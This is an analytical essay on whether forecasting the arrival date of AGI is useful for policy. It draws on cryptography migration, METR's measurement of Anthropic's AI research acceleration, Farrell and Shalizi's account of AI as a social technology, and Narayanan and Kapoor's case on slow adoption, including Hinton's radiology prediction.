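start date = date of the first attack − years to replace the system − years the data must stay secret

Suppose an attack that breaks current encryption becomes possible in 2035, replacing the encryption takes five years, and medical records have to stay private for ten. The replacement work should have begun in 2020, 15 years before there could be evidence of actual attacks.

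The example supports the lead-time argument, but the people who worked on the standards only needed to believe that the threat might arrive within a few decades and that replacing the world's cryptography would be slow. They didn't need a precise date for quantum computers, let alone a date for AGI.

Luck also played a part, since preparing for one threat does not always help with another. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was only a candidate, so nobody had to replace it in working systems. The next day, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking cryptography, because the move to new algorithms was already under way. Green's exception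 was if AI undermined all the hard problems cryptographers rely on.

Better forecasts might still have helped. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. If they had foreseen in 2024 how good AI would become at this kind of mathematics, they could have started earlier. The new date also suggests that rich technology companies, at least, can shorten some lead times under pressure, though a hospital with old equipment may be less able to do so.

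### Capabilities that matter before release

Even a very quick study of AI in use would have missed the cryptographic weaknesses, because the public could not use the models that found them. The general argument is:

1. Some capabilities change the dangers people face as soon as a model has them, even if only its developer can use it.
2. Deployment research studies systems in use, so it cannot detect such a capability before release.
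3. Therefore governments and developers need another source of evidence.

Sarma and colleagues consider some models a concern from the moment they exist, for example one that can help design dangerous pathogens. They want governments to have trusted access to unreleased models and enough skilled staff to assess them. Similarly, AI companies have adopted safety frameworks in which a dangerous capability triggers stricter precautions whether or not the model is on sale.

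An unreleased model can be dangerous because someone may steal it or another developer may soon build one as capable. Anthropic and OpenAI pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research. They restricted access to their findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also said they test models' cryptographic abilities before release partly to give defenders time to act.

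This is a strong argument for testing unreleased models, but a weak one for predicting when AGI will arrive. Researchers had to try the models to learn that a particular cryptographic method was weak, and knowing whether AGI was due in 2030 or 2050 would not have helped them find out.

A forecast becomes useful after the test because secrecy protects the public only until someone else makes the same discovery. Defenders therefore need to know whether other developers are six months or three years behind. The two companies presumably had some estimate when they chose the first half of 2027, though they have not published one. Such a forecast covers a single ability, and evidence about rival models could improve it.

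Test results also need context. Sarma and colleagues accept that a new capability may not help attackers much if they face practical obstacles to using it. For instance, someone who knows how hospitals update their software may judge the danger better than someone who has seen only the model's score.

Companies use their models internally long before they sell them, so the claim that deployment research cannot cover unreleased models is also too strong. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and that its staff were using such models in their research. An outsider with access could study that workplace much as a sociologist might study a law firm, and METR did something close to this at Anthropic.

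### Research that speeds itself up

METR was investigating the main premise of another argument for forecasting:

1. Deployment research describes the effects of systems that people have already used.
2. Those effects are a good guide to the next few years only if AI keeps changing at roughly the same pace.
3. AI is speeding up AI research inside companies, and the better systems that result may speed it up further.
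4. Therefore past effects are a poor guide to the next few years.

A field study might take 18 months from the first interview to publication. If the pace of AI progress stays the same during that time, the newest models will be 18 months ahead of the ones in the study when it is published. If the pace doubles, they will be ahead by as much progress as used to take three years.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in a September essay that this process, left unchecked, "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). He called on the industry to slow down.

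METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the evidence: benchmark scores for internal models, data on training and computing power, headcounts, records of code changes, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline requests, and midway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

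The main statistical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval leaves out some important uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks are, and that most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was 1.4.

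Most of the METR team accepted its overall estimate of a doubling, which covers only well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. The team guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic's employees gave a much larger figure for their own work. In informal polls, they reported being about 12 times as productive with the best internal model as without AI. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but even an accurate figure of 12 would be compatible with research that moves only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

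overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If AI does 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster (p = 0.55, s = 12), the overall speed-up is about 2. If AI did that share instantly, the speed-up would rise only to 2.2, because people would still spend as long as before on everything else, such as waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. For the acceleration to continue, AI would have to take over or shorten more of those remaining steps.

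METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it warned that it might be missing important ones. Outsiders cannot check this part of the assessment because the redactions to METR's report to Anthropic, which ran to about 100 pages, covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, the information an independent forecaster would most want.

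Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions also let the company with the best evidence about how fast AI is improving decide how much of that evidence the public sees.

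An earlier episode shows why independent access is useful. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. But it criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, and asked for better leading indicators. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was accelerating its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic conceded in a private version of the same report that the true figure might exceed 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

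METR established all this by measuring recent progress, without predicting when AGI would arrive. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who saw only public models could believe that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change of pace. Access to unreleased models' scores made that much harder to believe.

The acceleration argument weakens long-range forecasts as well as deployment research. If the pace of research is changing, old trends are a poor guide to future capabilities for the same reason that old field studies are a poor guide to future effects. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The argument most strongly supports frequent measurement of what is happening now. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several indicators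 in real time, because annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrived in the late 2020s.

### Is measurement enough?

Forecasters argue that governments can't replace prediction with frequent measurement, because a trend is useful only when someone projects it. METR's estimate describes October 2026, but a ministry designing a course for inspectors who will start work in 2029 has to assume something about AI in 2029. Assuming that AI will be much as it is today is also a forecast, and forecasts of slow progress have done badly recently.

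Sarma and colleagues propose a more modest role for forecasting. Even officials who prepare for several possible futures need to know what to watch and when to change their plans. Forecasting can help with both, and make surprises less likely, without predicting the exact year AGI will arrive.

This is a convincing case for forecasting specific capabilities over short periods. After Anthropic published its attack on HAWK in July, for example, a forecaster could have asked how soon AI would find weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Past results in code-breaking would have been relevant, and the forecaster would not have needed to define AGI.

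Predicting a date for AGI requires further assumptions about which abilities count and whether progress on one kind of task carries over to others. When METR first published its time-horizon trend, many readers thought it confirmed that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts objected in *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* that the study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. The same caution applies to a projection by Todd that Mowshowitz quotes. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Even if Todd is right, AI that can run a laboratory's research might still be unable to do much of the work in a hospital or a court.

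Knowing when AGI will arrive is most useful for preparations that depend on AI being general. If AI takes over one occupation, displaced workers can look for jobs in others. Sarma and colleagues warn that if it quickly takes over a broad range of cognitive work, comparable new jobs may not appear in time and retraining may not be enough. Forecasting AI's progress in programming or accounting alone would miss this danger, because the harm comes from many occupations changing at once.

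Even then, if reforming unemployment insurance takes five years, the government needs to know the probability that such AI will arrive in about the next five, not the exact year. One forecaster might have a median date of 2035 and another of 2050, but if both put the chance of arrival before 2032 at 15 per cent, they give the government the same reason to start now.

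## Why do some scholars want to study AI as a social technology?

Even if a government knew the odds of AGI by 2032, it would still have to guess how AI will affect the work of an unemployment benefits office. Farrell and Shalizi think researchers can study those effects now.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi treat AI as a social technology, a systematic means of reorganising relations among people. Markets, bureaucracies and democracy are older examples. The idea comes from a 2025 *Science* article they wrote with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. Farrell and Shalizi expect many of AI's most important effects to come from the way it combines with existing institutions.

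### Why large societies need summaries

The argument starts with Herbert Simon, who worked in political science, economics and computer science and was one of the founders of AI research. Simon held that human rationality is "bounded" because people have limited memory, attention and time, and can compare only a few options. So they "satisfice", or settle for a choice that is good enough. For example, an employer with 200 applications might hire the first person who meets a minimum standard and leave the rest unread.

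Institutions help people act together on a large scale despite these limits. In a market, a baker can respond to the higher price of flour after a failed harvest without knowing about the harvest. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell quotes Simon's description of bureaucracies and firms as "vast distributed computers" that, like markets, leave many decisions to people with local information.

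A price is a coarse-graining, a simplified representation that keeps some features of a complex reality and discards the rest. Macaques create one when they exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough ranking of who would beat whom, so no animal has to remember every past fight. Human societies of millions rely on prices, census categories and statistics such as GDP.

A coarse-graining is a summary that gives the same output for many different inputs, so a person who sees only the output cannot tell which input produced it. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy". Losing detail makes them usable, but it can be dangerous. Before 2008, central banks focused on a few economic variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the instability behind the financial crisis was building.

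A large language model is also a coarse-graining of an enormous body of human writing. Training reduces the text to statistical patterns, which the model uses to produce new text. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier job applicants. Farrell and Shalizi therefore see the model as more like a library or a market than a person, and they consider it a category error to see large models as early versions of self-motivated agents.

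### The Chicago grain grades

Simplifications can also move money from one group to another. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from *Nature's Metropolis*, William Cronon's history of Chicago. In the nineteenth century, grain was sorted into a few broad grades so that distant buyers in a national market could order it without inspecting it. Honest traders benefited from knowing what they were buying and selling.

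But the grades were crude, and the owners of grain elevators, the large warehouses that bought from farmers, learned to exploit them. Suppose the top grade allows up to 2 per cent dirt and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sells for 90 cents. One farmer delivers a bushel with 1 per cent dirt and gets $1.00, and another delivers a bushel with 2.5 per cent and gets 90 cents. When the elevator owner mixes them, the mixture has 1.75 per cent dirt, so both bushels sell at the top price. The owner paid $1.90 for the grain and sells it for $2.00 without cleaning it.

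Many farmers felt that the elevator owners were stealing from them, and unrest was considerable. But they found it hard to organise because the system looked technical and the rigging was difficult to explain. Every grade in the example above is accurate. More grades would have reduced the profit from mixing, but any cut-off leaves some grain just above it and some just below.

An inspector who checked only whether the grades were accurate would have missed the mixing, because it depended on how elevator owners used the grades. Someone who tests only an AI model's accuracy can miss its effects in the same way. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI to struggle to explain how, as the farmers did, and perhaps more so, because some patterns inside a neural network may not match any human concept.

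### What happens when AI meets an existing institution

By the time an AI system receives an official file, the institution has already left out some of the facts. For example, a woman applying for a disability benefit may not have seen a doctor for a year because the only clinic nearby closed, but the form has no box for that. If a gap in treatment usually meant recovery in past files, a system that learned from them might confidently reject her. A local official who knew about the clinic might phone her instead.

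In this case the two simplifications make each other worse, because the form omits the reason and the model fills in the most common one. But they could also compensate for each other. If the agency let the AI system phone applicants, the system might find out about the clinic, which an overworked official would not have had time to ask about.

Farrell and Shalizi describe several real institutions where the outcome is similarly open. China's leaders have trouble learning what happens in the provinces, so they have judged provincial officials by figures such as GDP growth, which the officials have learned to manipulate. AI summaries of local reports might give the leaders a clearer view, but officials whose careers depend on the summaries can tell their staff to write flattering reports. Whether Beijing or the provinces would gain depends on who controls the reports as well as on how good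 the model is.

The US armed services use different terminology, which can cause serious failures when they work together, and the Defense Department has a programme for agreeing on common definitions. Language models are very good at translating between jargons, and Farrell and Shalizi expect the benefits of this use to greatly outweigh the costs. The cost they have in mind arises when two services use different words because they do the job differently. A smooth translation could hide that difference until an operation went wrong.

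Governments also invite the public to comment on proposed rules. A model can sort thousands of comments into themes. But the most valuable comment may be one that raises a problem nobody had thought of, and the political scientist Daniel Berliner, whom Farrell and Shalizi cite, argues that AI is poor at picking out such problems.

Farrell and Shalizi write that nobody can predict the consequences of such collisions, but that researchers can map them as they happen. They do expect some things to carry over from one case to another, though: summaries will go on losing information, and people will go on manipulating them. These modest predictions are about kinds of effect and have no dates, but they help researchers decide where to look. If nothing carried over, the maps would have little use, since a study of one ministry in 2026 could not help a different ministry in 2028.

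### Can AI replace officials?

The essay's main example is bureaucracy, and it argues mainly against people who expect AGI to transform bureaucracy. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Like the essay, they build on Simon, arguing that if many of government's failings come from the limits of human attention and memory, AI without those limits might correct them.

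They describe two possible designs for an agency. It could become a single AGI system that runs many copies of itself at once and shares information among them. Or it could keep the structure the sociologist Max Weber described, with defined offices, a hierarchy and written rules, and fill the offices with AI agents. They expect both designs to speed up decisions, and the Weberian one to make them more predictable.

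Farrell and Shalizi reply that limited attention is only part of the difficulty, because agencies also pursue conflicting goals that have no common measure. Simon and two co-authors had given American examples. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration had to choose between reviving the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. During the Second World War, the War Production Board had to balance wartime needs against civilian ones.

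A computer can optimise only if someone tells it what to maximise. With two goals, the instruction might be:

score = w × military output + (1 − w) × civilian output

Here w is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much military output matters. Suppose plan A produces 80 units of military goods and 40 of civilian goods, while plan B produces 60 and 70. If w is 0.5, plan B wins by 65 to 60. If w is 0.8, plan A wins by 72 to 62. A computer can find the best plan for any w and rule out plans that are worse on both counts, but it can't determine what w should be.

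Farrell and Shalizi, following Simon and the political scientist Charles Lindblom, argue that ministers cannot set all the weights in w in advance and leave the rest to the machine, because conflicts between goals arise at every level of an organisation. A clerk who decides whether to pay a doubtful claim now or check it first is weighing hardship against fraud. Officials also revise their goals as they learn what is feasible, and they coordinate much of their work by adjusting to one another rather than by following orders.

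Farrell and Shalizi's own essay suggests a way around part of this problem. They think a language model could explain in detail how China's national economic strategy applies to making ball bearings, even if no senior official had ever considered the question. A system that could extend a minister's priorities to new cases would need far fewer explicit instructions. They warn that it might answer the same question differently depending on the wording, and that officials could exploit this. Better models might be more consistent.

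They also worry about blind spots around facts that embarrass a regime, which a better model might not fix. In Maoist China, provincial statistics overstated the harvests, the central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A more capable planner with the same statistics could easily have made the same mistake.

The trade-off argument is limited because human officials don't know the correct value of w either. It shows that a political choice remains however capable AI becomes, but not that a person has to make it each time. Justifying human officials takes a further reason, such as who has the right to decide or who answers for mistakes. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that a core purpose of bureaucracy is to carry out legislation in a way that people can trust, and that this requires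 officials who are moral agents. If so, AI might help with one purpose of an agency while interfering with another.

Whether perfectly obedient AI would improve government also depends on whom officials should serve. Farrell raises this in *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, a post about the essay and Elon Musk's project to cut the US government. He thinks speculation about AGI helped inspire that project. Someone who believes that officials exist to carry out their leaders' orders will see such AI as an improvement. Other reformers want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public and use their knowledge of local circumstances. For them, it would be a loss to replace an official who might object with a system that never does.

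Bullock and colleagues are closer to this view than the essay suggests. They warn that AGI may lack the ethical nuance to deal with competing values, recommend combining it with human judgement, and regard the centralisation of control as perhaps the most important of several dangers. They describe a single vast system as one form an agency could take, but do not predict that it will take over. Krier later expected AGI to be a "distributed ecosystem of different models", in a post reproduced in *we need new set of concepts ontology* (2025).

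The two sides still disagree about how much AI could do for governments. Bullock and colleagues think AGI would be so much better at most government tasks that good governance would "essentially demand" widespread automation, and they want governments to prepare with forecasts and scenarios. They also fear that AGI would give states unprecedented powers of surveillance. Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI makes it easier to monitor people but doubt that it will necessarily tell rulers what they most want to know. They cite the political scientist Eddie Yang, who argues that repression stops people from expressing dissent openly and so removes the data a model would need to predict unrest.

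### Are Farrell and Shalizi making a forecast?

Farrell and Shalizi write that they are not trying to predict the future, but they also conclude that enthusiasts are wrong to expect AI to take over the work of bureaucracies. They apply this conclusion even to "any plausible version of AGI descended from current technologies". This is a forecast that is in one respect bolder than most AGI timelines, because it covers every future system of that kind and has no end date.

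Part of the essay's argument does not depend on how the technology develops. If no calculation can determine w, that will still be true in 2060. Other parts do depend on it. Farrell and Shalizi expect models to remain hard to interpret, to become less coherent as they reason for longer, and to do badly on unusual cases, and new evidence could count against any of these expectations. However, the words "plausible" and "descended from current technologies" make the argument harder to disprove. If an AI system did run a ministry well, a defender could say that it came from a different technology. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made a similar complaint about loose definitions of AGI.

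In March 2025, Farrell and colleagues wrote that more data and computing power would not turn large models into intelligent agents, though they accepted that some future AI might be one. Their claim about large models has already run into difficulty, because the systems that reached METR's 27-hour time horizon were large models working as agents.

Developers achieved this partly through new kinds of training, so the narrow claim about data and computing power may still be correct. Farrell and colleagues could also reply that companies complete long projects without being persons, and that a true agent forms its own goals and revises its beliefs by checking them against the world. But if they mean that, an employer or a minister cannot use their claim to judge how much work the systems will be able to do.

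Farrell has sometimes discussed timelines too. In an August 2025 post, *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, he acknowledged that models had improved but said that "even Sam Altman", the head of OpenAI, had begun to play down AGI. The AI 2027 team's November 2026 revision pointed in the opposite direction.

### Does AI have to do badly on unusual cases?

The most technical part of the essay is the claim that all statistical models give up some accuracy in unusual situations to do better on average. Training reduces the average error, and common cases make up most of the average. Suppose that a benefits office has 99,000 ordinary claims and 1,000 unusual ones, and can choose between two systems:

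| | Errors on ordinary claims | Errors on unusual claims | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 2,970 (3%) | 400 (40%) | 3,370 |
| System B | 3,960 (4%) | 100 (10%) | 4,060 |

An office that looked only at the total would choose A, even though A is four times as likely to get an unusual claim wrong.

However, this trade-off is between systems of similar ability. A much better system could make fewer mistakes than either A or B on both kinds of claim. The statistics also don't imply that AI will do worse than people on unusual cases, which is what matters for replacing officials.

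Results from 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that AI cannot cope with novelty. The ARC-AGI-3 test gives AI unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March, people could solve every puzzle and the leading models scored below 1 per cent. By November, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models.

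In mathematics, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. A proof of an open problem is by definition not in the training data, so "summary" is a poor description of a model that can produce one. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) takes up the *Science* article's idea of AI as a cultural technology and discusses it alongside research in which AI produces new game strategies and scientific results.

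These successes only partly carry over to government offices. A mathematician can check a proof, so an AI system can fail many times without doing harm. In the puzzles, the system gets feedback on its actions. But a benefits office may never learn that it wrongly turned someone away, because the person may give up.

It is also often hard to notice that a claim is unusual, whereas everyone knows that an open problem is open. Farrell and Shalizi quote the computer scientists Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observe that an official can use a strange case to rethink what a policy means, while an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, perhaps with misplaced confidence. Alkhatib and Bernstein were writing in 2019 about simpler systems, and a current model can ask questions and flag doubts if its users let it. But in the closed clinic example, a model given only the form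 lacks the fact it needs, however well it reasons. The 30-point gap between the two setups for GPT-6.2 Astra is another sign of how much a model's results depend on the setup around it.

Human bureaucracies also have serious faults. Bullock and colleagues describe software at the US tax authority that automatically opens audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners. It selects these people partly because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules to handle, and the audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. More capable AI might overlook trivial discrepancies and handle rich people's complicated returns. *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025) reports that 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and suggests that AI could speed up the first review of their documents. An AI system that made somewhat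 more mistakes on unusual cases might still save lives if officials checked its rejections and everyone else got an answer sooner.

A researcher could test whether officials or an AI system handle claims better by giving both the same past claims, including a known number of unusual ones, and comparing their mistakes on ordinary and unusual claims. Neither general facts about statistical models nor a score on ARC-AGI-3 can answer that question.

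### Is a detailed description more useful?

Farrell and Shalizi decline to test their approach against accounts that centre on AGI. They say the comparison would be unfair because a complex description is bound to be more accurate than a stylised argument, "although often far less useful". This is a large concession, because an official who must soon decide whether to buy an AI system gets little help from hearing that it will solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

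By these scholars' own theory, a description of AI in government is itself a coarse-graining, a summary that leaves out detail. A description that left nothing out would be unusable, so researchers still have to decide which details matter for which decision. Cronon's account of Chicago's grain trade is useful because it leaves out almost everything except who could mix grades of grain and who lost by it. The essay offers many good questions about AI and bureaucracy but does not yet have a finding as definite as Cronon's.

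One published response, Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, agrees with the essay and uses an idea from Marx to explain why the story of superhuman machines attracts people. The idea is that people mistake the products of human labour for independent forces. The response also notes that when the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea of a technological "Singularity" in 1993, only one of his four routes to superhuman intelligence was a computer that became superhuman by itself. The others involved networks of computers and their users, closer links between people and machines, or improvements to human biology. Marx's idea may explain why the story is popular, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

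People who expect AGI soon have a more direct objection, which Farrell himself described in *Understanding AI as a social technology*. To someone who finds *AI 2027* convincing, changes in how bureaucracies work look like "irrelevant froth" beside the question of whether humanity will survive the next few decades. Farrell and Shalizi consider that scenario a myth, but they don't estimate how likely it is. A reader who gives it a 10 per cent chance could accept their whole account of grain grades and government offices and still want someone to forecast when AGI will arrive.

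## Does slow adoption make the arrival date less important?

Farrell and Shalizi study what AI does to the institutions that adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more interested in how long adoption takes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that the date when AI gains an ability says little about when that ability will change the economy. They distinguish four processes:

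- Invention: researchers develop new AI methods, such as large language models.
- Innovation: companies turn those methods into products.
- Adoption: a person or organisation decides to use a product.
- Diffusion: use spreads through society, and organisations change to take advantage of it.

A new method affects the economy only after companies build reliable products with it and users reorganise their work. Both steps require experiments, and experiments on patients, passengers or employees are slow however good the software is. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects to take decades, even if researchers could speed up progress in methods without limit.

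They also hold that AI's risks, like its benefits, come mainly from deployment rather than development. Without that claim, their argument would cover jobs and productivity but not a dangerous unreleased model.

### Why adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor, with colleagues, compiled about 50 uses of "predictive optimisation", in which an organisation makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do or what will happen to them. For example, courts use it to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of the systems relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the slow adoption of newer methods largely to safety, because a complex model can fail in ways that its developers did not test for.

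Their example of such a failure is a tool from the health software company Epic Systems that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One test of such a tool is how often it gives a patient with sepsis a higher risk score than a patient without it. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Epic told customers its tool was right at least 76 per cent of the time, but outside researchers found 63 per cent, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

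The sepsis tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already suspected. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool did no better than chance in a later test, when researchers gave it only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests.

The case is good evidence that a developer's test results can mislead, but not that adoption is slow. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that more than half of US hospitals use Epic's tool. Epic also sells hospitals their record systems, which presumably made the tool easy to add. AI built into ordinary office software could spread just as easily, whether or not it works well.

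Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of games with driving is more convincing. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but progress took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone. Offices have a milder version of this problem. Much of what employees know is not written down, so each organisation may have to find out for itself where an AI system goes wrong.

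Electrification shows how much reorganisation can matter. Factory owners gained little when they first installed electric power. The large gains came after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines, given workers more autonomy and changed hiring and training. That reorganisation helps to explain why productivity took decades to rise.

People who forecast AI's capabilities can also miss what effects it will have. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companions and cases of "AI psychosis" surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections had not happened. Nobody could have predicted these outcomes from test scores, because they depended on what people chose to do with chatbots.

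### Radiology after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, separates this prediction from the advice Hinton drew from it.

The prediction was roughly right about capability. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that AI has matched or exceeded physicians' performance, and that about three-quarters of some 1,400 AI-enabled medical devices are for radiology. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, however, reports that models beat people on standard tests but have trouble doing as well in hospitals.

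The advice was bad. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, and their caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, according to *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places that year, according to Works in Progress.

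Hinton has explained the mistake in more than one way. In 2025 he said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. In June 2026 he was more critical of himself, saying in essence that it was a bad prediction, according to Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He gave two main reasons, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length. The first was that demand for health care is elastic, so doctors order more scans when they become cheaper and faster to read. The second was that he had misunderstood the job, because he based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans.

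Both reasons fit a simple calculation:

radiologists needed = number of scans × hours of work per scan ÷ hours each radiologist works

Gans puts diagnosis at about a third of radiologists' time. If AI halves the time each diagnosis takes, and the rest of the work grows in line with the number of scans, the work per scan falls by a sixth. A 20 per cent increase in scans would then be enough to keep every radiologist employed. If AI took over diagnosis completely, scans would have to rise by 50 per cent to do the same.

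It is less clear that AI caused the increase in scans. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) points to an ageing population and doctors' fear of being sued, and reports that AI is not yet doing enough to ease heavy workloads. Demand might have grown almost as much without AI. The law also protects radiologists, because Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a reading only if a licensed physician does the final review.

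These protections may not last. In April 2026 the largest public hospital system in the United States was considering replacing some radiologists with AI, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). The AI used in radiology is also narrow. It reads scans but leaves radiologists their other duties, such as advising colleagues and monitoring patients. AGI, by most definitions, could do much of that work too. The economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thinks radiologists' experience shows that most jobs are fairly safe for now, but he makes an exception for AGI.

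Hinton's advice did some harm even though training programmes did not follow it. A physician writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions, and the United States now has a shortage of radiologists. Specialist training often takes five or six years, so someone deciding in 2016 how many radiologists to train needed a forecast. A useful one would have covered the number of scans, the time AI would save on each and the rules on who must sign the report, as well as the date when AI would read an image better than a doctor.

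### Preparing without a date

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should make it a goal to reduce uncertainty about AI and should build resilience, the capacity to withstand a shock and go on functioning. They reject setting policy by estimating the probability of a catastrophe and weighing costs against benefits. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but AI catastrophes have no comparable record, and experts' estimates differ enormously.

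To reduce uncertainty, they want governments to fund research on what happens after a model gains a dangerous ability. For instance, little is known about how criminals and hostile states use AI. The AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it misses harms that journalists don't hear about or don't consider newsworthy. Governments could require companies to report how people use their products and what goes wrong, and could tell researchers which kinds of evidence would help governments make decisions.

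Many resilience measures would be useful whatever happens to AI. Examples include protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government, and helping software developers use AI to find security flaws before attackers do.

Encouraging companies to release open models, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to justify on those terms. Narayanan and Kapoor favour it because it prevents a few companies from controlling the technology and gives defenders access to it. They acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course. A government can do that without a date for AGI, but only if somebody is tracking what the newest models can do.

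### Could AI spread faster than electricity did?

By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, less than two years after the first mass-market product came out. Personal computers had reached only 20 per cent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a computer was expensive, whereas anyone can try a chatbot for free, and that most people used AI too rarely for it to matter much. AI use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

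Those figures are more than two years old. Todd's more recent figure uses a different measure but is still small, at 5.7 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025.

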